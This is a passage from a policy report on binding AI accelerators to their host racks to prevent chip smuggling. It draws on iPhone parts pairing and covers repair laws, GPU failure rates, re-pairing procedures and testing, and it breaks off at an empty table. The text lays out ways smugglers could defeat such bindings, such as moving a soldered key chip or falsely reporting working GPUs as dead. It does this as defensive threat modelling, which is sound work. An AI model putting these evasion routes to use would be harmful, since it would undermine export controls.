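4. If they don't, the phone may show a warning, switch off some functions or reject the part.
5. After an approved repair, Apple's software sends the processor keys that let it overwrite the old number with the new one.

iFixit tested the consequences by swapping parts between iPhone 14s of the same model, so every part was genuine. Speakers worked normally. Displays worked too, but lost automatic brightness and True Tone, a feature that matches the screen's colours to the surrounding light. Batteries powered the phone, which no longer reported their condition. The front camera stopped working altogether, and so did Face ID, the facial recognition that unlocks the phone.

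A new logic board caused all these problems at once, because it didn't recognise any of the parts. Replacing the only keyholder in a bound rack would affect its 72 GPUs in the same way.

In an iPhone, the host checks the part and imposes the penalty. This works for Apple because a stolen iPhone display is useful mostly in another iPhone, which also runs Apple's software. A smuggler controls the server that receives a stolen GPU and could remove any check the server performs, so the GPU itself has to check the host and not run unless the check passes.

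iFixit's *Banning Parts Pairing Won’t Lead to More iPhone Theft* notes that anyone can buy a device that rewrites the serial numbers on many parts. Alternatively, a repairer can desolder the chip from the broken part and move it to the replacement. Alexandre Isaac, who runs a soldering school in France, puts the equipment at about $1,000 and the work at 30 minutes to an hour, according to iFixit's *How Parts Pairing Kills Independent Repair*.

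According to Apple's repair manual *iPhone Introduction*, Apple's software must also link the Face ID and Touch ID (fingerprint) sensors to the Secure Enclave, a protected circuit on the logic board.

### From a fingerprint sensor to most of the phone

Pairing began with the iPhone 5s and its fingerprint sensor, according to Apple's *Longevity, by Design* (2024). It later spread to parts with no obvious security role. iFixit's count of parts that could cause trouble after a repair rose from one in 2016 to three in 2017 and seven in 2023, according to a New York Times report quoted in *iPhone Parts Pairing* (2023). The European Right to Repair campaign counted two parts with digital serial numbers in 2015 and nine in 2020. The two counts probably differ because some parts with serial numbers still work normally after a swap.

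Apple began selling parts to the public in 2022. Customers had to give their phone's serial number when they ordered, then contact Apple's staff by chat or phone to finish the repair. iFixit complained that nobody could stock spare batteries before knowing which phone needed one. Independent shops also couldn't reuse parts from broken phones without losing functions.

In April 2024, Apple announced that it would allow repairs with used genuine parts, starting with some recent models (Apple, 2024). The phone would calibrate the parts itself, and most parts orders would no longer need a serial number. Apple also extended Activation Lock, which ties a phone to its owner's Apple account, to individual parts. Repair Assistant, the tool for finishing repairs, arrived with iOS 18 in September 2024 (MacRumors, *iOS 18 Includes 'Repair Assistant' For Configuring Genuine Apple Replacement Parts*, 2024).

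The first version was unreliable. iFixit swapped the logic boards of two iPhone 15 Pros, and one phone kept restarting whenever the tester tried to calibrate a part. A second tester did the same with two standard iPhone 15s and got several network errors. He then switched to a Wi-Fi network without a login page, and the back glass and rear camera passed calibration. The display and battery stayed locked until he signed in to the Apple account they belonged to. The front camera failed in both tests, even though it was genuine. Both phones recovered once they had their original boards back.

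iFixit later found the tool "seamless" on the iPhone 16. In iFixit's *An Update on iPhone Repairability Scores*, the iPhone 15 went from 4 to 7 out of 10, although its hardware hadn't changed, because parts from another phone of the same model now worked fully after almost any repair. This is fairly strong evidence that the change was real, since iFixit had campaigned against pairing for years and had little reason to flatter Apple. The iPhone 12, 13 and 14 kept their old scores, because reused parts still lost functions in them.

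### Finishing a repair today

To use Repair Assistant, the owner opens the phone's parts and service history in Settings and chooses "Restart & Finish Repair". According to Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair*, the phone needs Wi-Fi, more than 20 percent battery and the latest version of iOS. Wi-Fi networks with login pages don't work, which fits what iFixit's tester found.

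The supported parts depend on the model.

| iPhone model | Kinds of part that Repair Assistant handles | Can it use parts from another phone of the same model? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and later | Up to 6 | Yes |
| 15 | 5 | Yes |
| 14 | 5 | No |
| 12 and 13 | 4 | No |
| SE (third generation) | 2 | No |

During the repair, the phone downloads the part's calibration data. Apple's *About iPhone Parts and Service History* explains that the company measures each part at manufacture and stores the results on its servers. The software also checks whether certain used parts came from a phone with Activation Lock switched on. A new logic board needs a separate procedure called System Configuration. If that procedure fails, the repairer has to contact Apple's parts store for help.

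If a part belongs to someone else's account, the phone labels it "Locked To Owner" and requires that account's login details, Android Authority reported. A buyer who can't supply them has to go back to whoever installed the part. Apple won't service a locked part under warranty or accept a phone containing one for trade-in.

On most models, a phone with an unfinished repair still works, though the new part may perform less well. A new Face ID or Touch ID sensor can't unlock the phone or approve payments until calibration is complete. The owner also has to finish the repair before a service appointment, according to Apple's *Prepare your iPhone or iPad for a service appointment*.

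The iPhone 18 Pro models are stricter. Their camera doesn't work at all until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone. Apple's instructions don't give a reason, but the new camera has an adjustable aperture, so it may need calibration more than earlier ones did. The main camera module is physically easy to replace (Lilly, *iPhone 18 Pro Teardown Reveals Brilliant Upgrades And Costly Repair Traps*, 2026), so the software is now the larger obstacle.

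### Calibration, security and theft

Apple's best technical argument for pairing is calibration. No two displays or light sensors are quite identical, and True Tone needs accurate measurements of both. Storing those measurements on a server instead of on the part also protects them if the part's memory chip is damaged. But these reasons only justify identifying the part and downloading its data. Before 2024, Apple had the data for genuine used parts and still didn't let owners load it.

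The security argument applies mainly to Face ID and Touch ID, because a thief might install a sensor that accepts anybody's face or finger. Apple cites a 2023 study in which researchers bypassed three popular fingerprint sensors on PCs. John Ternus, then Apple's head of hardware engineering, said that Apple has "no way of validating" other companies' sensors, according to iMore's *iPhone parts pairing doesn't 'block third-party parts from working'*.

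iFixit replies that the owner could enter the phone's passcode before pairing a new sensor. Google already publishes software that lets owners of its Pixel phones pair a replacement fingerprint reader. This is a good objection, because it shows that a phone maker can protect the sensor without deciding who does the repair.

Apple also stated in June 2024 that biometric sensors were the only third-party parts it disabled, and that the cameras in those parts still worked. That is hard to reconcile with iFixit's tests, in which front cameras failed after a swap between two phones of the same model. Those cameras were Apple's own, so the tests don't strictly contradict the statement, but it would be odd for Apple to treat another company's camera better than its own.

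Pairing also makes repairs more expensive. The New York Times reported that replacing a shattered screen through Apple's approved channels typically cost nearly $300, about $100 more than at an independent shop using another company's screen. Apple denies that it uses pairing to win repair business and points out that it does less than a third of out-of-warranty repairs, but that share doesn't show how many repairs it would do without pairing. Customers also returned refurbished phones that worked perfectly but displayed warnings.

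Both sides also disagree about whether pairing deters theft. In early 2024, iFixit argued that it didn't, because a phone treated a stolen display like any other replacement. iFixit instead credited Activation Lock with deterring the theft of whole phones. After Apple introduced this lock, iPhone theft fell by 50 percent in London, 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York.

These falls are large enough to suggest that the lock helped, but before-and-after figures can't separate its effect from that of policing or other changes. They also don't measure the effect of the lock on parts, which came about a decade later. That lock is probably a weaker deterrent, because on most models it only restricts calibration, and a thief can still sell a display that works without True Tone. A locked iPhone 18 Pro camera, however, would presumably be worthless, because its buyer couldn't finish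 the repair.

Thieves have also found a way around the whole-phone lock. One convicted thief told the Wall Street Journal that he watched people in bars type their passcodes and then stole their phones. With the passcode, he could turn off the lock and wipe the phone. Thieves will probably target people who can release governed chips in a similar way.

Apple has since dealt with several of iFixit's criticisms.

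| Criticism | What changed |
|---|---|
| Genuine parts from another phone lose functions | Fixed for most repairs on the iPhone 15 and later, not on the 12, 13 or 14 |
| Owners need Apple's staff to finish a repair | Owners can use Repair Assistant |
| Warnings about parts keep reappearing | iFixit found the new repair history "not pushy" |
| Other companies' parts lose True Tone and battery health | Apple promised to stop disabling these in 2024 |
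| Phones don't recognise stolen parts | Activation Lock now covers parts |
| Recyclers can't unlock devices they acquired legally | Worse, because the parts can now be locked too |

Owners often donate or recycle a phone without turning off Activation Lock. Before 2024, a recycler could still strip such a phone for parts. John Bumstead, who refurbishes MacBooks, told iFixit that every part in a locked device was now "condemned to death". The lock reduces the value of honestly recycled parts as well as stolen ones, because the phone can't distinguish between them.

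### Repair laws that restrict pairing

Oregon passed the first US law against parts pairing in March 2024. Apple sent a representative to oppose the draft's ban on parts pairing, although the company supported the rest of the bill. According to iFixit, the draft would have required Apple to stop blocking True Tone, automatic brightness and battery health after third-party repairs, and to let owners finish installing a replacement front camera they hadn't bought from Apple.

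The final act, Senate Bill 1596, forbids manufacturers to use pairing to stop an owner or independent repairer from installing a working part or enabling its functions, to reduce a device's performance, or to show misleading warnings about unidentified parts if the owner can't immediately dismiss the warnings. The ban covers only products first made and sold after the start of 2025, so it doesn't apply to the iPhone 15 or 16. It covers the iPhone 18 Pro, and that phone's camera rule could conflict with the ban if Repair Assistant rejected a working camera from another manufacturer.

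Oregon's act covers only consumer equipment, meaning products generally used for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not apply to data-center accelerators. The act also leaves room for anti-theft locks. iFixit, which supported the ban, stressed that Activation Lock and the phone networks' blacklist of stolen phones could continue as before.

Colorado passed a similar law a few months later, which took effect in January 2026. It matters more for accelerators because it doesn't seem to be limited to household products. If the law covers servers, a chipmaker that bound GPUs to racks on its own initiative might have to give owners and independent repairers a way to re-pair them, which would be hard to combine with a regulator's veto. A federal law that required binding would override a conflicting state law. The Chip Security Act wouldn't require binding, though, so a company that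 chose it to comply with the Act couldn't count on that protection.

The EU's repair directive, which has applied since the end of July 2026, forbids manufacturers to use software that impedes repair, including repair with second-hand or compatible parts. It is narrower than the EU-wide ban on pairing that iFixit predicted in early 2024, because it allows exceptions for "legitimate and objective factors" and covers only listed products. Servers are on the list, alongside phones and washing machines, but the directive concerns goods bought by consumers, so it has little bearing on a company that buys racks of GPUs.

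The EU's 2019 design rules for servers apply to business equipment too. They forbid manufacturers from joining, fastening or sealing servers in ways that prevent the removal of processors, memory or graphics cards for repair or reuse. The rules cover physical joints, not software. A binding probably complies because a technician can still remove the GPU, although it can't then run elsewhere without approval. A sealed tamper-resistant enclosure, which nobody may open, looks harder to reconcile with the rules.

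None of these laws seems to have been written with governed chips in mind. Legislators who want binding should explicitly exempt it, on the condition that an owner whose host fails gets a new pairing quickly and at a fair price.

### What carries over to accelerators

Apple's move away from ordering each part for a specific phone is worth copying. If operators had to name a rack for each spare GPU before delivery, they couldn't keep a general stock of spares. Pairing the GPU when a technician installs it avoids this problem. To keep unpaired spares away from smugglers, the authority could assign each one to a site when it is sold and later approve pairing only with racks at that site.

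The check on used parts would also suit accelerators. Repair Assistant checks whether a display is genuine and whether someone has locked it, regardless of where the owner bought it. When an owner scraps a rack, the authority could confirm that its GPUs are genuine and that nobody has reported them missing, then approve them for other racks.

Apple's requirements for an internet connection and current software would cause more trouble in a data center than in a home. Some sites are offline, and operators often keep the same firmware for months because an update might disrupt a training run. Technicians should therefore be able to bring in binding records on a storage device, as with offline licenses. A GPU should need new firmware only if the old version has a serious security flaw.

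iFixit's testers restored both phones by putting the original boards back. That is a good property for a binding too, since a technician who suspects a switch tray can try another one and undo the change if it doesn't help. But one tester noticed that the phone then showed no obvious trace of the swap. The owner of a phone may not care, whereas a regulator would want each accelerator to keep a record of failed checks, because a GPU that spent a week in a strange rack deserves some questions.

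An owner's password, which can unlock smartphone parts, wouldn't be enough for governed chips, because the owner may be the smuggler. A designer could use two locks, one the owner controls to deter theft and one the authority controls to enforce the rules. A GPU would run in a new rack only after both the owner and the authority approved it. This would protect honest owners better than a single lock, but a forgotten password could make an authority-approved GPU unusable, just as forgotten passwords do to recycled phones.

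Accelerators are easier to manage than phones because they have few owners. Apple has to automate its checks because hundreds of millions of people use iPhones. If 5 percent of 100,000 governed GPUs needed re-pairing each year, the authority would get about 14 requests a day, few enough for a person to review each one. The high price of a GPU also justifies that effort. An official could compare the request with the site's repair records, or ask for the failed GPU to be returned, which would not be worthwhile for a $300 screen.

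Data centers also employ professional technicians, who can follow a more complicated procedure than phone owners can. But smugglers can be skilled too, and high hardware prices give them more reason to try. Phone repairers move identity chips between parts with about $1,000 worth of equipment, to save a customer the cost of a display or battery. Moving the component that holds a bound rack's key could free 72 GPUs worth about $2.5 million. If that component is a small chip soldered to a switch tray, a smuggler could probably move it to a spare tray abroad in an afternoon, and it would still sign correctly.

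Solder therefore protects the keyholder much less than it might seem. The host's key would be safer inside the main switch chip, which is far harder to remove and remount. A quorum spread over many trays would multiply the smuggler's work.

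## Replace failed accelerators and release sold ones

The estimate of 14 re-pairing requests a day assumed that 5 percent of 100,000 GPUs need re-pairing each year. Published failure figures can help check that assumption, but most count interrupted training jobs, and few interruptions lead to a part being replaced.

### Interrupted jobs and broken parts

The best-known figure, now mainly of historical interest, is Meta's 2024 report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s (cited in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer data from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, the paper reports a failure every 18 minutes, or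 80 a day. The smaller job's rate would give only 29 a day at that scale, so either the larger cluster was less reliable per GPU or the two figures count different things.

About a fifth of the interruptions in the smaller job weren't hardware failures. Numerical errors on just seven servers caused 37 of the others.

Even a real hardware fault often leaves the GPU usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of how often restarting the training software on the same hardware fixed a failure. Restarting fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Some of the remaining failures didn't need new parts either, because a restart doesn't fix every software or network fault. On the cluster that Lablup studied, software or network faults caused most of the failures that repeated restarts couldn't fix.

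Operators also "replace" a faulty GPU by moving its job to a GPU in another server. Binding wouldn't slow this down as long as the standby GPUs are already enrolled, because both GPUs stay in their hosts. Software can move the job without human help. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on one cluster of newly introduced accelerators, the share of hardware failures that software resolved automatically rose from 43 percent in March to 98 percent in July.

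Counts of GPUs that technicians physically replaced are much rarer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, studied a Korean cluster of NVIDIA B200s, which are Blackwell-generation GPUs. The last column below shows their counts converted to yearly rates.

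| Cluster | Period | Recorded problems | GPUs replaced | Yearly replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | 14,821 errors | 4 | 0.4% |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | 1,821 errors | 2 | 0.8% |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 55 days | 17 failure events | At least 1 | 1.3% |

These rates are well below 5 percent, but they come from tiny counts. With only two replacements, the true rate for Delta's H100s could plausibly be from 0.1 to 3 percent. Delta's H100s were also busy only 41 percent of the time on average, while the B200s ran at over 99 percent during stable training. There seems to be no comparable public count for H200s.

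Other sources suggest higher rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. That would be 24 to 60 percent a year, though it probably includes parts other than GPUs. Hoffman and Smith (2026), who both work for NVIDIA, say in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that a failure rate of 0.01 percent is "a daily guarantee" at more than 10,000 GPUs. If they mean 0.01 percent per day, that is 3.7 percent a year, but the line is from the summary of a talk and looks more like an illustration than a measurement.

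NVIDIA's warranty claims also rose from 0.17 percent of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 percent in the fourth, according to Warranty Week (2026). That increase suggests more repairs, but it can't be converted into a replacement rate because the claims are measured in dollars rather than in number of GPUs.

Failure rates can be much higher when hardware is new. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on NVIDIA's first 72-GPU racks, partly because of reliability problems. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent as engineers fixed recurring faults. An authority should therefore expect far more requests in a new site's first months than later.

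### How many re-pairings a year

Let N be the number of accelerators, a the share that technicians replace each year, and h the share of hosts they replace. A new accelerator needs one pairing. A new host needs one for every accelerator in it, so replacing a share h of the hosts affects the same share of accelerators. This gives

re-pairings per year = N(a + h)

If N = 100,000, a = 5 percent, h = 3 percent and each host has eight accelerators, the total is 100,000 × 0.08 = 8,000 a year, or about 22 a day. Failed accelerators account for 5,000 of these and failed hosts for 3,000. There are 12,500 hosts, so 375 fail each year, about one a day, and each failure strands eight working accelerators at once.

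An authority could treat each failed host as a single request, which would reduce the total to 5,375 requests a year, or about 15 a day. The next table repeats the calculation with the sourced accelerator rates. No source gives a separate rate for hosts, so h stays at the assumed 3 percent.

| Accelerator rate | Re-pairings per year | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, 5% | 8,000 | 15 |
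| Cui and colleagues, H100, 0.8% | 3,800 | 3 |
| Lablup, B200, 1.3% | 4,300 | 5 |
| IBM's rates, if every failure meant a new accelerator, 24–60% | 27,000–63,000 | 67–165 |

At the measured rates, hosts cause most re-pairings, even though they generate few requests. Measuring how often hosts fail would therefore be more useful than refining the GPU figures. A modest office could handle the workload even at IBM's upper figure.

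The number of re-pairings also depends on which part technicians replace. In a Vera Rubin rack, they would probably swap a whole compute tray, which holds four GPUs. One faulty GPU would then lead to four new pairings, and three working GPUs would leave the rack with it. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, this means up to 20,000 re-pairings a year, but still only 5,000 requests for failed GPUs.

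False refusals add to the work. If each of the 100,000 accelerators starts 50 times a year and the check wrongly fails once in 100,000 starts, the site has 5 million starts and 50 lockouts a year. That is about one a week, which is tolerable. At the error rate of one in 2,000 from the example of two combined PUFs, the site would have 2,500 lockouts a year. Most false lockouts should disappear if the accelerator repeats the check before locking. If errors are independent, two failures in a row at one in 100,000 would happen at this site about once in 2,000 years. The remaining lockouts would mostly come from lasting faults, such as a damaged binding record.

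### What a slow approval costs

If every re-pairing takes a week, about 150 accelerators are waiting on average, or 0.15 percent of the fleet. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guess, that operators would typically tolerate a 1 to 2 percent cost increase for governance hardware. A week's wait seems tolerable by that standard, at least for a large site.

Small sites are more exposed, as a licensing problem at Lablup's cluster shows. The cluster had 63 servers, and its training job needed 60 at once. After technicians replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so servers couldn't rejoin the pool and the job couldn't restart for hours. Lablup attributes two slow recoveries, of 9.65 and 3.25 hours, to infrastructure problems like this one. During the longer one, missing licences kept 480 GPUs from training.

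Suppose this cluster had the illustrative failure rates, and each failure kept a server out for a week while the owner waited for approval. With all three spare servers available, the job would be short of servers for less than a day per year. But Lablup's operators often kept suspect servers out of the job, which used up the spares. With one spare left, the job would be short of servers about 10 percent of the time.

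Lablup's operators solved their problem by using floating licences, which any server can take from a shared pool. This approach doesn't transfer directly to binding, because a pool only limits how many accelerators run and doesn't tie any of them to a host. The nearest equivalent is to enrol spares before they are needed.

### The replacement procedure

Owners could misuse a replacement procedure in two main ways. They could report working accelerators as broken and sell them, or they could claim that a host abroad is a replacement at the declared site. The procedure below is meant to prevent both.

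1. **Report the fault.** The operator sends the authority the accelerator's identity, its host and the error codes. If the accelerator can still sign, it signs its own log.
2. **Retire the old identity.** The authority marks the accelerator's public key as retired and issues a record with a higher counter and no host. If the accelerator can still communicate, it stores this record and signs a receipt. From then on it rejects its old pairing.
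3. **Enrol a spare.** A technician installs the spare and tests it in diagnostic mode. The spare and the host then sign the authority's nonce and each other's public keys.
4. **Approve.** The authority confirms that the spare is genuine, belongs to this site and isn't on a list of stolen parts. It also confirms that the host is at the site, from a recent location check or inspection, and signs the new binding record.
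5. **Record.** The spare stores the binding record, and the authority updates the register that links accelerators, hosts and sites.
6. **Return the failed part.** The operator sends it to an approved depot by a deadline. Until the depot confirms its identity, the register lists it as missing rather than broken.

The last step matters because an owner could report working hardware as dead. Suppose an owner has a working eight-GPU server and, over several months, reports all eight GPUs and the host as dead. If none of them receives a retirement record, they still form a complete, valid set, so the owner can ship the server abroad and it will start normally. A location check wouldn't raise an alarm, because nobody expects an accelerator reported dead to reply.

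A signed receipt would prevent this, but many broken accelerators can't produce one. Of the seven replaced GPUs in the table of clusters, the four A100s wouldn't start and the server could no longer detect the B200. The two H100s had memory faults, so they might still have been able to sign. The depot will therefore often receive a part that can't prove its identity, and the smuggler could send a dead gaming GPU with the right label. Staff would have to examine the chip itself, perhaps by powering its security circuit directly and reading the identity from its fuses. Sites that let no hardware leave could have an inspector watch them destroy the part.

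A failed host is easier to handle. Its eight accelerators still work, so each can accept a new record and sign a receipt, and will then no longer run with the old host. The authority mainly has to confirm where the new host is. It should still collect the old host's key chip, because any accelerator falsely reported dead would still run with it.

Manufacturers often repair returned accelerators and send them to other customers. The depot should therefore keep the retirement record in place so that a repaired accelerator won't run until the authority approves its next host.

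### Approving a spare

Approving spares in advance is the fastest option. For its 72-GPU racks, NVIDIA recommends running 64 GPUs and keeping eight as spares, or giving those eight low-priority work that can stop at any time, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*. If all 72 are enrolled from the start, the first eight replacements need no further approval. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, a rack loses 3.6 GPUs a year, so the spares would last about two years. At the failure rate of Delta's H100s, they would last nearly 14 years.

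Enrolled spares are also of little use to a smuggler, because they run only in their own rack. But an owner could overstate failures to get more spares than the rack needs, then send the supposedly failed GPUs abroad with their host. Spares on a shelf are riskier if the authority lets them pair with any rack at the site, because a smuggler who moves one rack can fill its empty slots with them.

According to the same article, technicians can swap a failed switch while the rack keeps running, because a rack has 18 switches and 64 GPUs need only 16. A binding that kept its only key in one switch would remove this advantage, which is another reason to use a quorum or a backup keyholder.

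A second option is a local approval device, a sealed computer at the site with its own signing key. The authority certifies this key and sets a quota, for example 40 pairings a month. The device works offline and approves a pairing in minutes. But the owner could carry it abroad or forward requests to it, then pair diverted accelerators with foreign hosts until the quota runs out. Someone who extracted the key could ignore the quota. The authority can limit the damage by restricting the device, in its certificate, to named hosts and spares. A smuggler would then also have to ship one of the named hosts.

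The quota must allow for chance variation in failures, which leaves proportionally more room for false claims at small sites. Suppose the quota should block an honest owner in no more than one month in a hundred. A site with 504 GPUs replaces about two a month at the illustrative rate but needs a quota of six. An owner who used up the surplus with false claims could divert about 47 GPUs a year, or 9 percent of the site. A site with 100,000 GPUs replaces about 417 a month and needs a quota of 465, so its owner could divert only 0.6 percent of the site a year.

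This assumes that the authority knows the real failure rate. If it sets the large site's quota at 5 percent a year but only 0.8 percent of the GPUs fail, the owner can report more than 4,200 working GPUs as failed each year. At $35,000 each, those GPUs are worth about $150 million. The authority should therefore set a generous quota while the hardware is new, then renew it only for parts the depot has received.

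It should also set quotas by site, not by server, because failures tend to recur on the same servers. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. One server in Lablup's cluster failed three times in six weeks. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes another machine that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. Repeated replacement requests from one server are a reason to inspect it, but not good evidence of fraud.

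With central approval, the authority reviews each request itself, so it can compare sites, notice an unusual number of failures and check the new host's location before signing. But the review relies on people and documents, so an owner could submit copied error logs, bribe an official, or present a rack abroad as a new one at the old address. To counter this, the authority could require a second official to approve large batches and ask the manufacturer whether the error codes fit the returned parts.

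Combining enrolled spares with central approval is probably the best arrangement. The spares cover urgent failures, so the authority can take its time restocking them and wait for the failed parts to arrive first. Local devices make most sense at offline sites, where technicians can't easily get a quick answer from outside.

### Releasing an accelerator

When the authority releases an accelerator from its old binding, it can put the accelerator in a transit state, in which it has no host and cannot run any outside work until it is enrolled at a named site. A thief who intercepts the shipment therefore can't use it. The authority should reserve full release, which lets an accelerator run anywhere, for accelerator models that are no longer restricted by any rule.

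| Event | Who asks | How a smuggler could abuse it | What the authority should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Seller and buyer | Sell to a shell company with a false address | Enrolment at a site that an inspector or location check has confirmed |
| Lease return | The leasing company | Invent a leasing company abroad and "return" the racks to it | Proof that it owned the accelerators when the lease began |
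| Repossession | Lender | Lend to one's own shell company and let it default | The same checks as for a sale |
| Manufacturer's insolvency | Owners who need new pairings | Buy the bankrupt company's signing keys and certify false parts | Approval keys that never belonged to the manufacturer |
| Scrapping | Owner | Report working accelerators as scrapped and sell them | A signed final retirement or witnessed destruction |

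When accelerators are sold, the seller and buyer both sign the request, and the authority approves the destination before they leave. If the buyer never enrols them, the authority should investigate them like any others that have stopped reporting. A sale of the whole company is harder to notice, because someone who buys a data-center operator's shares gets control of its racks without moving or re-pairing anything. The authority would therefore need owners to report such sales.

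**Lease return.** The leasing company owns the accelerators, but its customer runs them. The customer shouldn't be able to release them alone, since that would make theft easy, or to block their release, since it could then use them as leverage in a rent dispute. The leasing company should therefore hold the owner's lock, and the authority should be able to act on the company's request to release them once the lease has ended. Moving the racks to the next customer counts as a new placement and needs its own approval.

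**Lender repossession.** AI cloud companies have borrowed billions of dollars against their GPUs, and their lenders expect to sell the GPUs if a borrower stops paying. A binding makes the GPUs less valuable as collateral if release is slow or uncertain. If GPUs lose 30 percent a year in value, a six-month wait costs the lender about 16 percent of what they were worth. Lenders would probably want the authority's advance promise to accept a default notice or court order in place of the borrower's consent. This promise should cover only the change of owner, so that a lender in a country where the chips aren't allowed could sell them to an approved buyer but not move them to its own country.

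The same rule would help if the owner itself went bankrupt. Its staff might leave without handing over the password to the owner's lock, so whoever the court appoints to sell the assets needs a way to replace it. The authority should confirm the court's order with the court directly, because smugglers have already forged simpler documents.

If a manufacturer goes bankrupt, its creditors may want to sell its signing keys. A buyer with ties to smugglers could use them to certify a false host, or a diverted accelerator under a new identity. To guard against this, the authority should keep its own list of every key that the manufacturer certified before the bankruptcy and reject any that appear later. Owners would also lose their source of spares and firmware fixes. The authority couldn't supply either, but it could allow owners to use second-hand accelerators from closed sites as spares.

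**Scrapping.** When an owner scraps a working accelerator, the chip can sign a final statement and then blow its fuses to disable itself permanently. This is much less risky than permanently disabling a chip after a failed check, because the owner has asked for it. But it destroys hardware that someone else might use, so the authority should offer a resale first. Host key chips need the same treatment, because a scrap dealer who kept them would have the missing half of any pair that someone had falsely reported as dead.

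### Who approves, and what if they disappear

The number and choice of approvers for changing a binding can depend on the type of change. One approver could be enough for a routine repair, two for a move to another site, and three for a full release. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar scheme for changing the rules in their own hardware, which would accept an update only if enough named parties had authorized it, with different parties for different kinds of update.

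These approvers may have to keep operating for many years. Goedecke, a blogger, reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server, and that Google said it had eight-year-old AI chips running at full capacity. Both companies have reason to present their hardware as durable, but accelerators clearly can outlive a government's policy, an agency or a young chipmaker.

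If the only approver disappears, the accelerators keep running and losses build up gradually. At the illustrative rates, about 77 percent of a fleet would still work after five years without replacements. But some of those accelerators would have lost their hosts, so only 66 percent of the fleet could run. In a fleet of 100,000, about 11,000 working accelerators would be unusable because no one could sign the approval to pair them with new hosts.

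Having several approvers reduces this risk. If the buyer's government, the seller's government and a neutral body each hold a key, and any two can approve a move, moves can continue when one key is unavailable. However, two approvers can also overrule the third, which a government worried about smuggling may refuse to accept. If all three must agree, each has a veto, and the loss of any one key blocks every move.

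The approvers can also name a successor. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. In a binding, the current authority could sign a record that replaces its own public key with a new agency's. This only works if the accelerator keeps the public key in protected memory that a signed update can change, because fuses can't be rewritten. The old authority also has to sign the record before it loses its signing key.

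The authority could prepare for its own sudden disappearance by creating a final release for each accelerator in advance and leaving the files with a trusted third party. At 500 bytes each, the releases for 100,000 accelerators would take up 50 megabytes. Each would carry the highest possible counter value, so the accelerator would accept it regardless of its pairing history. The third party could hand them out only after an agreed event, such as a year in which the authority answered no requests. Anyone who stole the files could release every accelerator, so it would be safer to encrypt them and split the key among several holders.

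An automatic expiry date would need no third party, but it's a worse choice for governed chips. An accelerator can't easily measure how much time passes while it's switched off. It could instead count its operating hours and release itself after, say, 70,000 hours, or eight years of constant use, but then a smuggler would only have to buy old accelerators.

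## Test whether the binding holds

A regulator should verify that an accelerator stops working when it is separated from its host. The owner may have years alone with the hardware and enough money to hire experts. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas here the users could be the attackers. A vendor's description of the design proves very little, so the evaluator needs samples, test results and records.

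### Six properties to test

| Property | Evidence that would show it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unique secrets | Every sample has its own key, and a laboratory that learns one sample's secrets can't unlock another | Two devices share a key |
| A host identity that nobody can copy or carry along | The keyholder makes its own key, can't export it, and stops signing if someone takes it out of the rack | An accelerator runs with a copy, or with the original keyholder in another rack |
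| A check that fails closed | The accelerator stops whenever its host is missing, slow or faulty, across its whole range of temperature and voltage | It runs after an error, a reset or a switch to a service mode |
| Protected updates | It rejects unsigned and outdated firmware, and the check still works after every approved update | An old or unfinished version starts |
| Guarded approval keys | Several people must act together, and the authority can account for every signature | A valid binding record that nobody remembers approving |
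| Complete records | Every accelerator ever made is in the register, with a host, in transit or retired | The count doesn't match the factory's |

A designer is most likely to overlook the second property. O'Gara and colleagues mention "component pairing", which compares identifiers much as an iPhone does, as a way to counter the factories that rebuild gaming cards. Such a pairing fails the test if anyone can copy those identifiers.

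To show that a check fails closed, an evaluator must do more than start the accelerator once with its host and once without. Most failures will probably occur in the states between, such as when a host restarts halfway through an update. The accelerator also mustn't behave better during a test than in normal use. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees helped make cars that passed emissions tests by cutting their emissions only when they detected a test. An evaluator should therefore buy some samples anonymously and run ordinary AI work on them.

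A check also fails if it wrongly refuses too often. To be 95 percent confident that it does so less than once in 100,000 starts, an evaluator needs about 300,000 starts without a false refusal. If each restart takes five minutes, 100 accelerators can complete them in under 11 days.

The authority needs testing as much as the hardware does, because Petrie and Aarne list the theft of authorization keys among the likely attacks. One useful drill is to declare a key stolen and measure the time until every accelerator rejects it.

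According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. Until GPUs have one, the evaluator can't rely on a GPU's own record of which racks it has been in, and has to compare the authority's register with the factory's records and the hardware on site.

### What a security certificate covers

Vendors will probably offer a FIPS 140-3 certificate as evidence. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that hold and use keys. Independent laboratories test the modules, and the United States and Canada both accept the results. The standard has four levels, and AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarises the physical requirements for each. The right-hand column applies them to a chip that holds a rack's key.

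| Level | Physical requirements | What it would mean for the keyholder |
|---|---|---|
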